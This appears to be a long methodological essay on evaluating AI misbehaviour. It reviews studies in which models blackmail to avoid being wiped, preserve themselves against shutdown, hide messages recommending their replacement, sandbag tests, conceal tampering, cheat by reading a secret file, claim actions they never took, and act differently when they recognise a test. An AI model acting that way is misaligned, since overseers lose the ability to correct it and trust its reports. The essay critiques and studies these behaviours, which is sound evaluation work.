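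Running each variant more often does not solve this. With ten runs of each, about three of the 200 variants would have the message hidden in at least two runs, an observed rate of 20% or more. If the evaluator took the most striking of these and ran it ten more times without the threat, the rate would probably fall to zero or 10%.

The remedy is to use the old runs only to choose the scenario, then make new runs with and without the threat. In this example, both new sets would show a rate of about 2%, and the supposed effect would disappear. Wu and Xiao followed this practice by trying each candidate wording on twelve decisions, choosing one, leaving those decisions out of every analysis and collecting all their data afresh.

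New runs do not remove every bias. If the evaluator keeps adjusting the scenario while the threat is in place, they may end up with details that increase hiding only in combination with that threat. A comparison would then show a genuine effect in this scenario that is unlikely to appear in others. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing their adjustments on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models. But 89% of their runs gave the model a goal and 75% included a conflict, so the adjustments had more chance to increase misbehaviour in those conditions. This could have exaggerated the effects of goals and conflicts. The researchers don't think this was a major problem, but they accept that their results may not carry over to more natural settings.

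### Model version and date

A rate can also change because the model has changed. Wu and Xiao found that models with no information about their partner gave up the credit roughly 60% of the time at one point and 93% within days, even though they requested the model by the same name. Either figure, published as a fact about that model, would soon have been wrong.

Comparisons between conditions were mostly more stable. On one Claude model, giving fell from 100% to zero when the prompt reported that the current partner had kept a credit earlier, while the same report about someone else made no difference. These contrasts persisted across model versions, and five of six model configurations showed the same pattern, though one of the five responded more weakly. But one version responded strongly to a report expressed as a percentage, and another did not respond to it at all. Wu and Xiao conclude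 that researchers have to establish that each contrast is stable, and they report every rate with the model's identity and the date.

Other researchers have found that models can change while their names stay the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 commercial access points for more than four months, which detected 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. All but three of the changes affected models with openly published weights, which users might have expected to stay the same.

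These findings affect the order of the runs. Suppose that on Monday the assistant hides the original message 60% of the time and would hide the auditor version 30% of the time that day. If the evaluator tests the auditor version on Friday, after an update has raised that rate to 60%, the threat will seem to have no effect. Alternating between the versions on the same day avoids this, because any change in the model then affects every version about equally.

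The size of an effect in percentage points can also change while its direction stays the same. If a threat doubles the odds of hiding, it raises a rate of 60% to 75%, but a rate of 93% only to 96%. An evaluator who repeats the trial after the rate without the threat has risen from 60% to 93% might wrongly conclude that the effect has almost disappeared.

The model name in the request is not enough to identify the model tested. Some services also report which version answered, and the evaluator should save this with every run, along with the date, temperature, system prompt and tools. Wu and Xiao logged the reported version for their later runs but not for their earliest ones.

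### When only one trial is affordable

Sometimes an evaluator can make only one run, perhaps because each run takes an agent several days or involves a system that is hard to restore. One run cannot test an effect claim, so the evaluator should choose a claim that a single result could be strong evidence against.

The best scenario for testing the claim that the assistant never hides messages from the executive is the one most likely to make it hide one. To learn what the assistant usually does, the evaluator should instead list plausible scenarios and draw one at random before running any of them.

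Before the trial, researchers can test the tools separately, so that a software fault doesn't decide the outcome, and have a colleague apply the scoring rule to made-up transcripts. They should save the model's token probabilities if available, because these may show how close the assistant came to the other decision. They should also commit to publishing the result whatever it is.

A report of such a trial might read as follows, with every detail invented:

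> We tested the claim that this assistant never hides messages from the executive, which a single hidden message would refute. We wrote 12 office scenarios in which a colleague's message recommends replacing the assistant, and drew one at random without having run any of them before. On 2 December 2026 we ran that scenario once at temperature 1. The appendix contains the model version reported by the service, the system prompt, all messages, the tool definitions and the full transcript. Before the run, we decided to count the message as hidden if the assistant neither forwarded it nor mentioned it in the daily summary. The assistant dismissed the message and did not mention it, which refutes the claim. The 95% interval for the rate of hiding in this scenario runs from 2.5% to 100%. We did not run the scenario without the recommendation, so we do not know whether the recommendation caused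 the assistant to dismiss the message.

Without the sentence about earlier runs, readers could not tell this trial from one in which the evaluator tried 40 scenarios and stopped the first time the model hid something.

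## What one transcript shows beyond its outcome

The outcome of a run, such as whether the assistant hid a message, gives at most one bit of information. The transcript can also contain thousands of words of reasoning, because many models write out their thinking (their chain of thought) before they act. Suppose the assistant wrote this invented passage before dismissing the message: "If the executive reads this, I will be replaced. Perhaps I should pass it on anyway. No, it can wait." A reader will naturally take the first sentence as the motive and the second as a sign that the decision was close. If both readings were right, a single run would reveal an effect of the threat and something about the local rate, neither of which the outcome alone can establish.

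### Removing a stated reason

Researchers can test whether a sentence in a model's reasoning mattered by removing it and letting the model continue. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with a scenario adapted from earlier work at Anthropic. An AI assistant reads a company's email and learns that the chief technology officer is about to wipe the assistant and is having an affair. They collected 20 transcripts in which the model resorted to blackmail from each of four models (DeepSeek-R1, two Qwen models and Llama Nemotron Ultra). For every sentence of the reasoning, they restarted the model 100 times from just before that sentence. Another AI model sorted the final responses into six categories, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail.

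Let Sᵢ be the original sentence at position i and Tᵢ the sentence that the model writes there after a restart. Some restarts produce a sentence with much the same meaning, so Macar and colleagues used only those in which Tᵢ was sufficiently different, written Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ. The importance of the sentence is then

importance(Sᵢ) = D[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)],

where p(A) is the distribution of final responses with the original sentence in place and p(A′) is the distribution after its replacement. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution P is from another, Q:

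D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × log(P(a)/Q(a)).

It is zero if the two are identical, and it measures the size of a change but not its direction.

This measure has a weakness. A model that loses a sentence about its survival may write a similar one three sentences later, which would conceal any effect of the removal. Macar and colleagues therefore looked for the closest match to the lost sentence in each new continuation, restarted the model from there, and repeated this until no close match appeared. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. Their second measure of importance uses only continuations in which the idea never returns:

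importance++(Sᵢ) = D[p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)].

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds. Their importance on the second measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. To see how small that is, suppose there are only two outcomes and the model blackmails in 50% of continuations when the sentence is present. If removing it lowered the rate to 46%, the divergence would be

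0.46 × log(0.46/0.5) + 0.54 × log(0.54/0.5) ≈ 0.003.

A fall to 48% would give about 0.001, and a fall to 10% would give 0.37. Planning sentences, such as a decision to email the officer about the affair, had more influence. The first measure showed little difference between the kinds of sentence, so deleting sentences alone would have missed this.

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences about self-preservation into the reasoning, and the rate of blackmail again hardly changed. They suggest that such sentences are rationalisations after the fact. They call this a null finding and do not claim it settles whether current models try to preserve themselves, since a model's internal activity may not match what it writes.

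I think caution is also warranted because removing a sentence about survival leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt. The experiment therefore tests whether writing the sentence matters, and the threat could still influence the model by another route. An evaluator would have to change the threat itself to find out whether it matters. The prompt also included an instruction to consider what the model's situation "implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals", which makes remarks about survival more likely.

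### Changing the situation instead

In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made changes of this kind. In their scenarios, a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or give up some of its access. Agents acted to preserve themselves in 26% of 6,944 runs across 15 recent models. An AI judge also recorded the reason each agent gave.

When the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, runs in which the agent preserved itself and cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3% of the total, while runs in which it preserved itself and cited its task stayed at 12%. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the runs that cited the task and left those that cited the agent's fate unchanged. With the restricted mode, the agents' behavior seems to have changed as well as their wording, because the share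 of runs in which an agent's self-preservation blocked the outcome its user needed also fell, from 24% to 12%. An agent that does not face deletion has less occasion to mention it, but if only the wording had changed, the other reasons should have become more common to make up the difference.

These results are compatible with those of Macar and colleagues. A sentence about survival might indicate that a threat is influencing the model without being part of how the threat does so, just as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it. The two studies also used different models and scenarios. But the pattern in Zhang and colleagues' results appears only over thousands of runs, so one transcript in which an agent cites its own fate could easily be an exception. Zhang and colleagues also say that they cannot establish an agent's actual motives from its stated reasons.

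An agent's statements about its actions are also unreliable. Words and actions matched in only 43% of the runs with self-preservation. In 35%, the agent promised to take the required step and never did, and in another 9% it claimed to have taken a step it had not. Someone studying the message-sorting assistant should therefore check the tool-call record before believing a statement such as "I have forwarded this to the executive".

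Nobody seems to have repeated the resampling analysis directly on newer models. The method requires transcripts that end in blackmail, and the original scenario may no longer produce them. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tried to reproduce two scenarios from the same Anthropic work with four models, and none took the harmful action under any condition tested. The paper's explanation is that the scenarios have been public for so long that developers' training now makes models refuse them.

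### Reasoning that steers without explaining

The written reasoning still has some effect on what a model does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the model had chosen a different action. The model then gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the action that the transplanted reasoning had led to, and 13% to 17% to the action it had originally chosen for that prompt. This held even when the transplant was only the first tenth of the reasoning.

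Macar and colleagues used transplants to study influences that a model never mentions. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and gave the model the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time.

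The more of the reasoning Macar and colleagues supplied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. They call this nudged reasoning. Models given a hint also wrote "Wait" 30% less often. Someone looking for a single sentence in which the model lied might not find one, even though the text as a whole leads to the hinted answer.

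Other work confirms that models often don't mention what influenced them. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two models to judge ethical dilemmas and suggested that the person describing the dilemma was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered one DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72% to 63%, but a search of 500 of its responses found only 113 that acknowledged the suggestion. A small Gemma model's accuracy fell from 76% to 73%, and the search found four acknowledgements in 500 responses.

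A model can also give a wrong reason for its choice. In an example from *Would this change your answer?*, a user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and reasoned that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30. Moving the show did not change how famous it was, so its position mattered far more than the stated reason suggests. An evaluator who only read the original 30 transcripts would have found the explanation about fame quite convincing.

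### Forecasting reruns from one transcript

A transcript could help predict a model's behaviour even if it explains that behaviour poorly. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) describes models trained to make such predictions, called Behavior Forecasters. A forecaster takes a single prompt and the target model's reasoning and answer, and estimates either how often that model would give the same answer again or how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answer. The first quantity is a local rate, and the second is a set of effects within one scenario.

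The training labels came from rerunning the target model. For the first task, the researchers ran it ten times on each prompt. If c of n usable runs gave the same answer, each of those runs received the label (c − 1)/(n − 1), the share of the other runs that agreed with it. For example, if eight of ten usable runs gave the same answer, each of the eight would get 7/9, or about 0.78.

For the second task, they removed one part of the prompt at a time, such as a piece of evidence, and ran each shortened prompt ten times. If the share of runs giving the original answer fell from c₀ to c₁, the label for that part was (c₀ − c₁)/c₀, with negative values set to zero. They kept only prompts on which the model gave the same answer at least 70% of the time, so that ordinary variation between runs would not hide the effect of removing a part.

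Each forecaster began as a copy of the target model, and the researchers trained the whole copy on these labels. For comparison, they asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to make the same forecasts from the same transcripts. The table gives the Spearman correlation between forecasts and measured values, which is 1 if they rank the cases identically and about 0 if the forecasts are no better than random.

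| Target model and task | Forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B: repeating its answer | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| OLMo 3 7B: which parts of the prompt mattered | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5 2B: repeating its answer | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.5 2B: which parts of the prompt mattered | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The transcripts contained information about other runs that GPT-5.4 and Claude, both strong readers, mostly missed. Someone who takes "Perhaps I should pass it on anyway" as a sign that the assistant might decide differently next time is reading the transcript as those models did, and may do no better. The target model was no better at judging itself. When the researchers showed OLMo its own transcript and asked how stable its answer was, the correlation was at most 0.16.

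The forecaster's advantage varied by type of question. On logic puzzles, it predicted OLMo's consistency far better than Claude did (0.63 against 0.07). On fact-checking questions, Claude did slightly better than the forecaster (0.61 against 0.58). On mathematical word problems, neither predicted consistency well (0.14 and −0.04).

Levy and colleagues also tested how much the reasoning contributed by training forecasters without it. On the first task, the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.32, so the reasoning contained much information about whether the model would repeat its answer. They say that leaving it out substantially hurt performance on both tasks, but on the second the correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. Forecasters could apparently predict which parts of the prompt mattered almost as well from the prompt and the answer alone.

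Forecasters generalized only partly to new data. One trained on three kinds of fact-checking question and tested on a fourth reached a correlation of 0.31 for repeated answers, compared with 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.17 for Claude. When forecasters were trained on two of the three datasets and tested on the third, with each dataset held out in turn, the correlations for repeated answers were only 0.24, 0.12 and 0.01. Further training on examples from the held-out dataset raised these to 0.54, 0.19 and 0.44.

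The two target models were small, and every task had a short answer that a program could extract and compare. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how well forecasters would work on substantially different tasks. An agent that spends an hour on someone's inbox makes many decisions, so "the same answer" is much harder to define. A forecast for one scenario also does not give a general rate across scenarios.

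### Predicting the effect of an edit

The claims about prompt edits in *Would this change your answer?* come from a system called CHIVE, developed in Anthropic's fellowship programme, which covers a much wider range of behaviour. It works in four steps:

1. The target model gives 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. An investigating model reads the responses and flags anything unexpected that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt.
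3. An investigating agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses each time and records how the rate changes.
4. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

The researchers took up to two true and two false claims about the effect of an edit from each investigation. They then showed a predictor one transcript and asked for the probability that a given claim was true.

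The predictions were scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. For claims about Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5.5 scored 0.82, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.81 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.79. All three were well above chance, although Opus still misjudged about a quarter of the claims.

These scores probably overstate what one transcript reveals. Each claim included the measured rate of the behaviour on the original prompt, so the predictor already knew the result of 30 runs. The researchers also excluded edits with middling effects and behaviours with only a vague cause. Someone with a single transcript of the message-sorting assistant doesn't know whether it hides the message in 5% or 95% of runs, and has to come up with the edits as well as judge their effects.

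### Why looking inside the model did not help

The researchers also gave some predictors tools for reading the target model's internal activity. One tool answers questions about that activity, another describes it in plain language, and a third breaks it down into labelled features. None of them improved the predictions. Opus scored 0.81 with each tool, the same as without them, and Gemini's score fell to 0.65 with the plain-language descriptions.

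The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever how the feature affected the behaviour. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the causal link was explicit in the plain-language tool's output for only three. Weaker clues appeared in its output more often, but most were also apparent from the transcript.

Sometimes an interpretability tool misled the predictor. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The user had not mentioned that name; Gemma had copied it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of Gemma's internal activity referred to famous streamers, and "xqc" is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared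 nowhere else and answered correctly.

This matters for how people read claims about a model's state of mind. The summary of *Would this change your answer?* on Anthropic's website discusses such claims from the company's own safety reports, including one that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". That claim is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it viewed the bypass differently, which is a claim about other runs. The summary recommends treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive at most. The tools may still be useful where no clean edit exists, for example when a model has recognised a test without saying so.

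### What training added

Training improved the predictions considerably. The researchers showed Qwen3-8B its own transcripts and trained it on 36,824 claims about how edits would change its behaviour. Afterwards, it judged new claims about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, as did a much larger Qwen model with similar training.

The training also carried over to a situation it had not included, in which a user states an opinion before asking the model to judge someone's conduct. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes when asked whether it would have responded differently without the user's opinion. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its response and in 9% of the cases where it had not.

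Training the models to write explanations worked less well. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and they made the strongest readers' predictions worse.

CHIVE found no sign that a model's access to its own internal activity gives it an advantage in predicting itself. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same kind of claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true in reverse.

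*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. It trained Qwen3.6 27B, partly using CHIVE's method, to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate role, then tested whether it could detect lies, flattery and cheating in its transcripts. Qwen scored an average AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for another model that just read the transcripts. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.68 and 0.65, so access to its own activity seems to have helped Qwen. But the larger models also did worse than a reader with no special training, so their low scores may partly reflect training that suited them badly.

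### The runs behind a reading

Both kinds of training relied on many earlier runs. Levy and colleagues trained and tested their forecasts of repeated answers to OLMo's questions on 4,500 prompts with ten runs each, or 45,000 runs in total. Their other task required ten more runs for each part of a prompt they removed. For Qwen3-8B's training data, CHIVE carried out 28,330 investigations, most with at least five edits and ten responses per edit, which comes to well over a million responses.

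An evaluator who wanted to read the message-sorting assistant's transcripts in this way would need a similar history of repeated runs. They could write several thousand message-sorting scenarios, run each one ten times, and train a forecaster to predict from one run how often the assistant would make the same decision again. The forecaster would then need only one run of a new scenario, but the evaluator's reason to trust its forecast would come from all the earlier runs.

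If those scenarios were representative, the earlier runs would already give a good estimate of the general rate without a forecaster. The forecaster would be most useful for individual decisions in live use, where nobody has time to run the assistant ten times on every message. Levy and colleagues have this kind of application in mind, such as sending doubtful cases to a person for review. The evaluator would also need to recheck the forecaster after each update to the assistant, because the forecaster's training labels describe the old version.

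Without such a history, a transcript is probably most useful for suggesting what to test next. The assistant's remark that it will be replaced is a good reason to try the version of the message about the auditor, even if the remark had no influence. Coming up with hypotheses may be the easier part, though. In *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers described four odd behaviours to two older Claude models without showing them a transcript. At least 60% of the time, a model's first three guesses included the explanation that an earlier investigation had reached. To find out which guess is right, someone still has to change the prompt and run the model again.

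## Rival explanations of a striking run

Suppose the assistant hides the message recommending its replacement, then hides it again in nine of ten reruns. Luck is now an unlikely explanation. But the reruns also repeat any flaw in the scenario, such as confusing instructions.

An evaluator who claims that the assistant conceals threats to its own position therefore needs trials in which that claim and the rival explanations predict different results. The table lists a suggested trial for each of five rivals.

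| Rival explanation | Further trial | Result that would favour the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction: the assistant thinks "unimportant" covers anything about office software | Explain what counts as important, with examples that do not mention the assistant | It had been hiding messages about other software too, and now passes on both kinds |
| Forced choice: the assistant is unsure, but can only pass on or dismiss | Add a third option, such as asking the executive | It asks in most of the runs where it would have hidden the message |
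| Scoring error: the software records a dismissal that the assistant did not make | Read the tool-call record, and score made-up runs with known outcomes | The scorer reports hiding where there was none |
| Role-play: the scenario reads like a thriller and the assistant continues the plot | Keep the threat but make the office dull, then keep the drama but threaten the auditor | Hiding follows the drama, whoever is under threat |
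| Evaluation awareness: the assistant recognises a test and does what it thinks the test is looking for | Put the message into a replay of a real inbox, and separately vary what the test appears to be about | Hiding is rarer in the replay and changes with the apparent purpose |

Most of these would make the run a mimicker of concealment, though evaluation awareness can also act as a mask.

### The options and the rules

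A test's design can greatly change how a model appears. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, showed this with a text adventure. The player, GLM-5.2, had to find a hidden site and claim it with a token before running out of actions. It could also end the game by giving a verdict on the quest. Ordinary software, not an AI judge, determined whether a verdict was right. A real success ended the game immediately, so every verdict of "complete" was false.

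At first, the player could declare the quest only complete or unreachable. Bronder later added a third verdict, "incomplete", and ran the same four game maps again, ten times each:

| Outcome | Two verdicts allowed | Three verdicts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 22 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Unreachable | 16 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Incomplete | not available | 28 of 40 |
| Budget ran out | 2 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

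When the model was given a more modest option, it chose that option in most games, and strong claims ("complete" or "unreachable") fell from 38 of 40 games to 7 of 40. Someone who saw only the games without that option might have concluded that the model habitually claims to know things it doesn't.

The extra verdict may not be the only cause of the result. Bronder ran the two versions at different times, so the company hosting the model could have changed it in between. Bronder had also changed the instructions for a second model, which translated the player's words into game commands, so that it chose the weaker claim when in doubt. The results also don't show that the player was right to say "incomplete", because the game never counted that verdict as wrong.

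Bronder also added one sentence to the start of the game to explain that only claiming the right site with its token completes the quest, and that declaring it complete does not. On the same six maps, false verdicts fell from 18 of 59 games to 0 of 58.

There were no false verdicts partly because the player gave far fewer verdicts, in 10 games instead of 43. But at the earlier error rate, about four of those 10 would have been false, and the chance of none would have been only about 0.4%. So the sentence probably made the verdicts more accurate as well as less frequent, unless the 10 games happened to be easier to judge. The player also tried to claim a site in 42 games, up from 4, so many of the original false verdicts may have occurred because it lacked information about how to win.

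Single games were a poor guide even when the rules stayed the same. Bronder called a map stable if at least eight of its ten games ended the same way. In the two-verdict version, only one of the four maps was stable. On another map, the player declared the quest complete six times and unreachable four times.

How the game described the remaining budget may also have mattered. The player made strong claims in 38% of games when the narrator gave the budget as a plain number, and in 15% when the narrator described it as a lantern burning down. Bronder noticed this pattern only after seeing the data and treats it as a hypothesis. The experiments used one player model, one narrator model and one invented world, and Bronder does not claim that the effects would be the same size elsewhere. The results are still a good reason to vary a test's options and rules before attributing its result to the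 model.

### Errors in the score

In one of Bronder's games, the player wrote "But I do not halt yet." The translating model recorded this as a decision to stop, with the verdict "complete" and a confidence of 0.75.

Such errors were uncommon. Bronder checked 256 recorded decisions to stop and found that the player had clearly stated 245 of them. But 10 of the other 11 carried the verdict "complete", and 5 came from games with heroic narration. Excluding the doubtful cases lowered the rate of strong claims under heroic narration from 32% to 23%, taking it from joint highest of the three narrative styles to lowest.

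Scoring errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant hides a message in 1% of runs, and that the scorer wrongly reports hiding in 4% of the rest. About four in five flagged runs will then be errors. An evaluator who picks one flagged run to publish will probably publish a mistake.

The definition of the behaviour can also be too broad. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study of models that cheat at chess, in which OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. They accept that this supports the claim that o3 often cheats. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, and some of those could have been bad moves.

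A model may also give an honest answer to a question it has misunderstood. In 2026, Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues investigated the causes of several cases of suspicious behaviour, a practice they call model forensics. In one case, a model taking a maths test found a note from a "previous instance" of itself, which admitted to making the questions too easy so that nobody could accurately assess models for use in autonomous weapons. When the researchers later asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious about the test materials, DeepSeek R1 concealed the tampering in 47% of runs.

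R1 might not have counted the note as test material. To check, the researchers rewrote the note to say that the previous instance had tampered with the test for fun. R1 then failed to report it in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently took the question to cover the note.

The concealment also depended on who had tampered. When the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead of a previous instance, R1's concealment rate fell to 7%, a much sharper drop than in the other models tested. R1 expressed doubts about the note at similar rates in both versions, so distrust of the developer does not seem to explain the difference. Singh and colleagues think R1 concealed the previous instance's tampering more often to stay consistent with what it took to be its own earlier conduct. If so, "R1 conceals tampering" is too broad a description of its disposition.

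### What triggered the whistleblowing

The same researchers asked Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI, to improve a company's fundraising email to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used its product to track an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, Kimi added warnings to the email, and the researchers counted this as whistleblowing.

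They then changed the files to see what Kimi was responding to. When they replaced the surveillance with something mundane, whistleblowing fell to 0%, so Kimi was not just adding warnings to every funding email. When they removed the ethical content by making the product track vehicles instead of people, the rate fell to 35%. Removing the legal concerns or the risk to investors lowered it by only about 10 percentage points each. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several of these reasons together.

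An edit can fail to reveal a real cause when a model has several sufficient reasons to act, because removing one may make little difference. When the researchers moved the client from Myanmar to Sweden, the rate fell from 65% to 59%, which could easily be chance. But after they had removed several other reasons for concern, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%. An evaluator who finds that the assistant hides the auditor message just as often should therefore check whether something else in the office, such as an instruction to keep the inbox short, already makes it dismiss both.

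It would be natural to conclude that Kimi tends to expose wrongdoing. But the rate also depended on who would receive the email:

| Recipient | Whistleblowing rate |
|---|---|
| The company's board | 88% |
| New investors | 65% |
| A reporter | 29% |
| A licence regulator | 23% |
| Landlords | 11% |

A model that mainly wanted to expose wrongdoing should have been keen to tell the reporter and the regulator. Singh and colleagues conclude that Kimi was mostly protecting recipients who might lose money by acting on incomplete information. The behaviour was also not universal, since DeepSeek V3.2 never blew the whistle in this scenario.

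### Confusion or motive in R1 and o3

A dispute about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) in two other models shows how hard it can be to rule out an innocent explanation. In a scenario that Singh and colleagues adapted from earlier work, a model has to answer simple arithmetic questions. It reads in the documentation that if it gets more than half right, the developers will not deploy it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic. R1 sandbagged in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%.

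R1's written reasoning was full of uncertainty about whether the user wanted it to fail, which could explain what looks like self-preservation. The researchers therefore tried to make the user's intention clearer without telling the model to do its best. In one version, they removed a sentence saying that the test would help decide on deployment, marked the threat as a note for developers and made the documentation longer. In another, they moved the threat to a log of past changes, which said the policy still applied but models were not supposed to see it. With changes of this kind, sandbagging fell to 4.2% for R1 and 0% for o3. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions fully explained the sandbagging in both models.

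A researcher who had worked on an earlier, more extensive study of o3 objected to the explanation that the model was merely confused about what the user wanted. That study had varied what would happen if o3 scored too well. The model sandbagged when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when the consequence was unrelated to either. If confusion were the cause, the unrelated consequences should have led it to sandbag too.

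The forensics team replied that the user had said in the request that the test was to see whether the model could be deployed. Only a threat to deployment would conflict with that purpose and make the model wonder whether the user wanted a low score. To settle the matter, the team proposed removing the deployment wording from the request and varying the consequences again.

The earlier study's researchers had already collected such data. Under many of the other wordings, o3 still sandbagged significantly when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but it never sandbagged significantly when the consequences were unrelated. The forensics team accepted that this answered their objection and regretted writing that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour.

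The two sides still disagreed about how much the original edits had shown. The critic argued that some combination of edits will almost always make a misbehaviour disappear, so finding one is weak evidence that the model was confused. Searching for such an edit is circular analysis in reverse, since the usual form searches for a scenario that produces the behaviour. The forensics team answered that they had designed the edits for R1 and then applied them to o3 without further search. That is a good answer to the charge of searching, but the edits could still have changed more than the model's understanding of the user. For example, a threat in the middle of a longer document may attract less attention.

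The claim about o3 that survived is only that confusion does not explain all of its sandbagging, at least some of which seems to come from avoiding consequences related to deployment. The earlier study did not claim that o3 wanted to preserve itself. For R1, confusion remains the better-supported explanation, though the forensics team acknowledged that they should also test how R1 responds to different consequences.

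Asking a model whether it was confused would not have resolved the dispute. In another of the team's scenarios, Kimi K2 Thinking had to guess a secret number and often cheated by reading the file that contained it. When the team asked it about this afterwards, it called its conduct a legitimate solution about 80% of the time, but it never did so when they presented the same conduct as someone else's.

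### When a model recognises the test

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a collection of 746 transcripts from tests and real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

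This does not show that the models would notice a test unprompted, or act differently if they did. Summerfield and colleagues made this objection to a similar earlier study, pointing out that a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

A model that doesn't mention a test may still be aware of it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six open-weight models. In every model, they found a pattern that distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal pattern hardly predicted which outputs would. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic likewise reported significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model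 did not always state. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore treats stated awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness.

A common way to check whether test awareness affects a model's behavior is to compare runs where the model mentions that it might be in a test with runs where it doesn't. Singh and colleagues found that Kimi blew the whistle about equally often in both, and took this as a sign that awareness made little difference. But the comparison would not reveal an effect if Kimi suspected a test in nearly every run and mentioned it only in some.

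Changing what the model is told and seeing whether its behaviour changes is more informative. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which one added line told the model that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the result tentative, but such a large difference between successive versions suggests that findings about evaluation awareness can go out of date quickly.

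Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. In both, an agent working on a long task came across something like a warning or restriction and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

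Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation or a wrong one shifted the rate substantially, in opposite directions. An assistant might therefore hide the executive's message because it recognises a test and guesses that the aim is to keep the inbox short.

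Some evaluators try to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes a June 2026 study by Neo Research, which used a version of an Anthropic misalignment test. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of recognising the test and adjusting its responses, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%.

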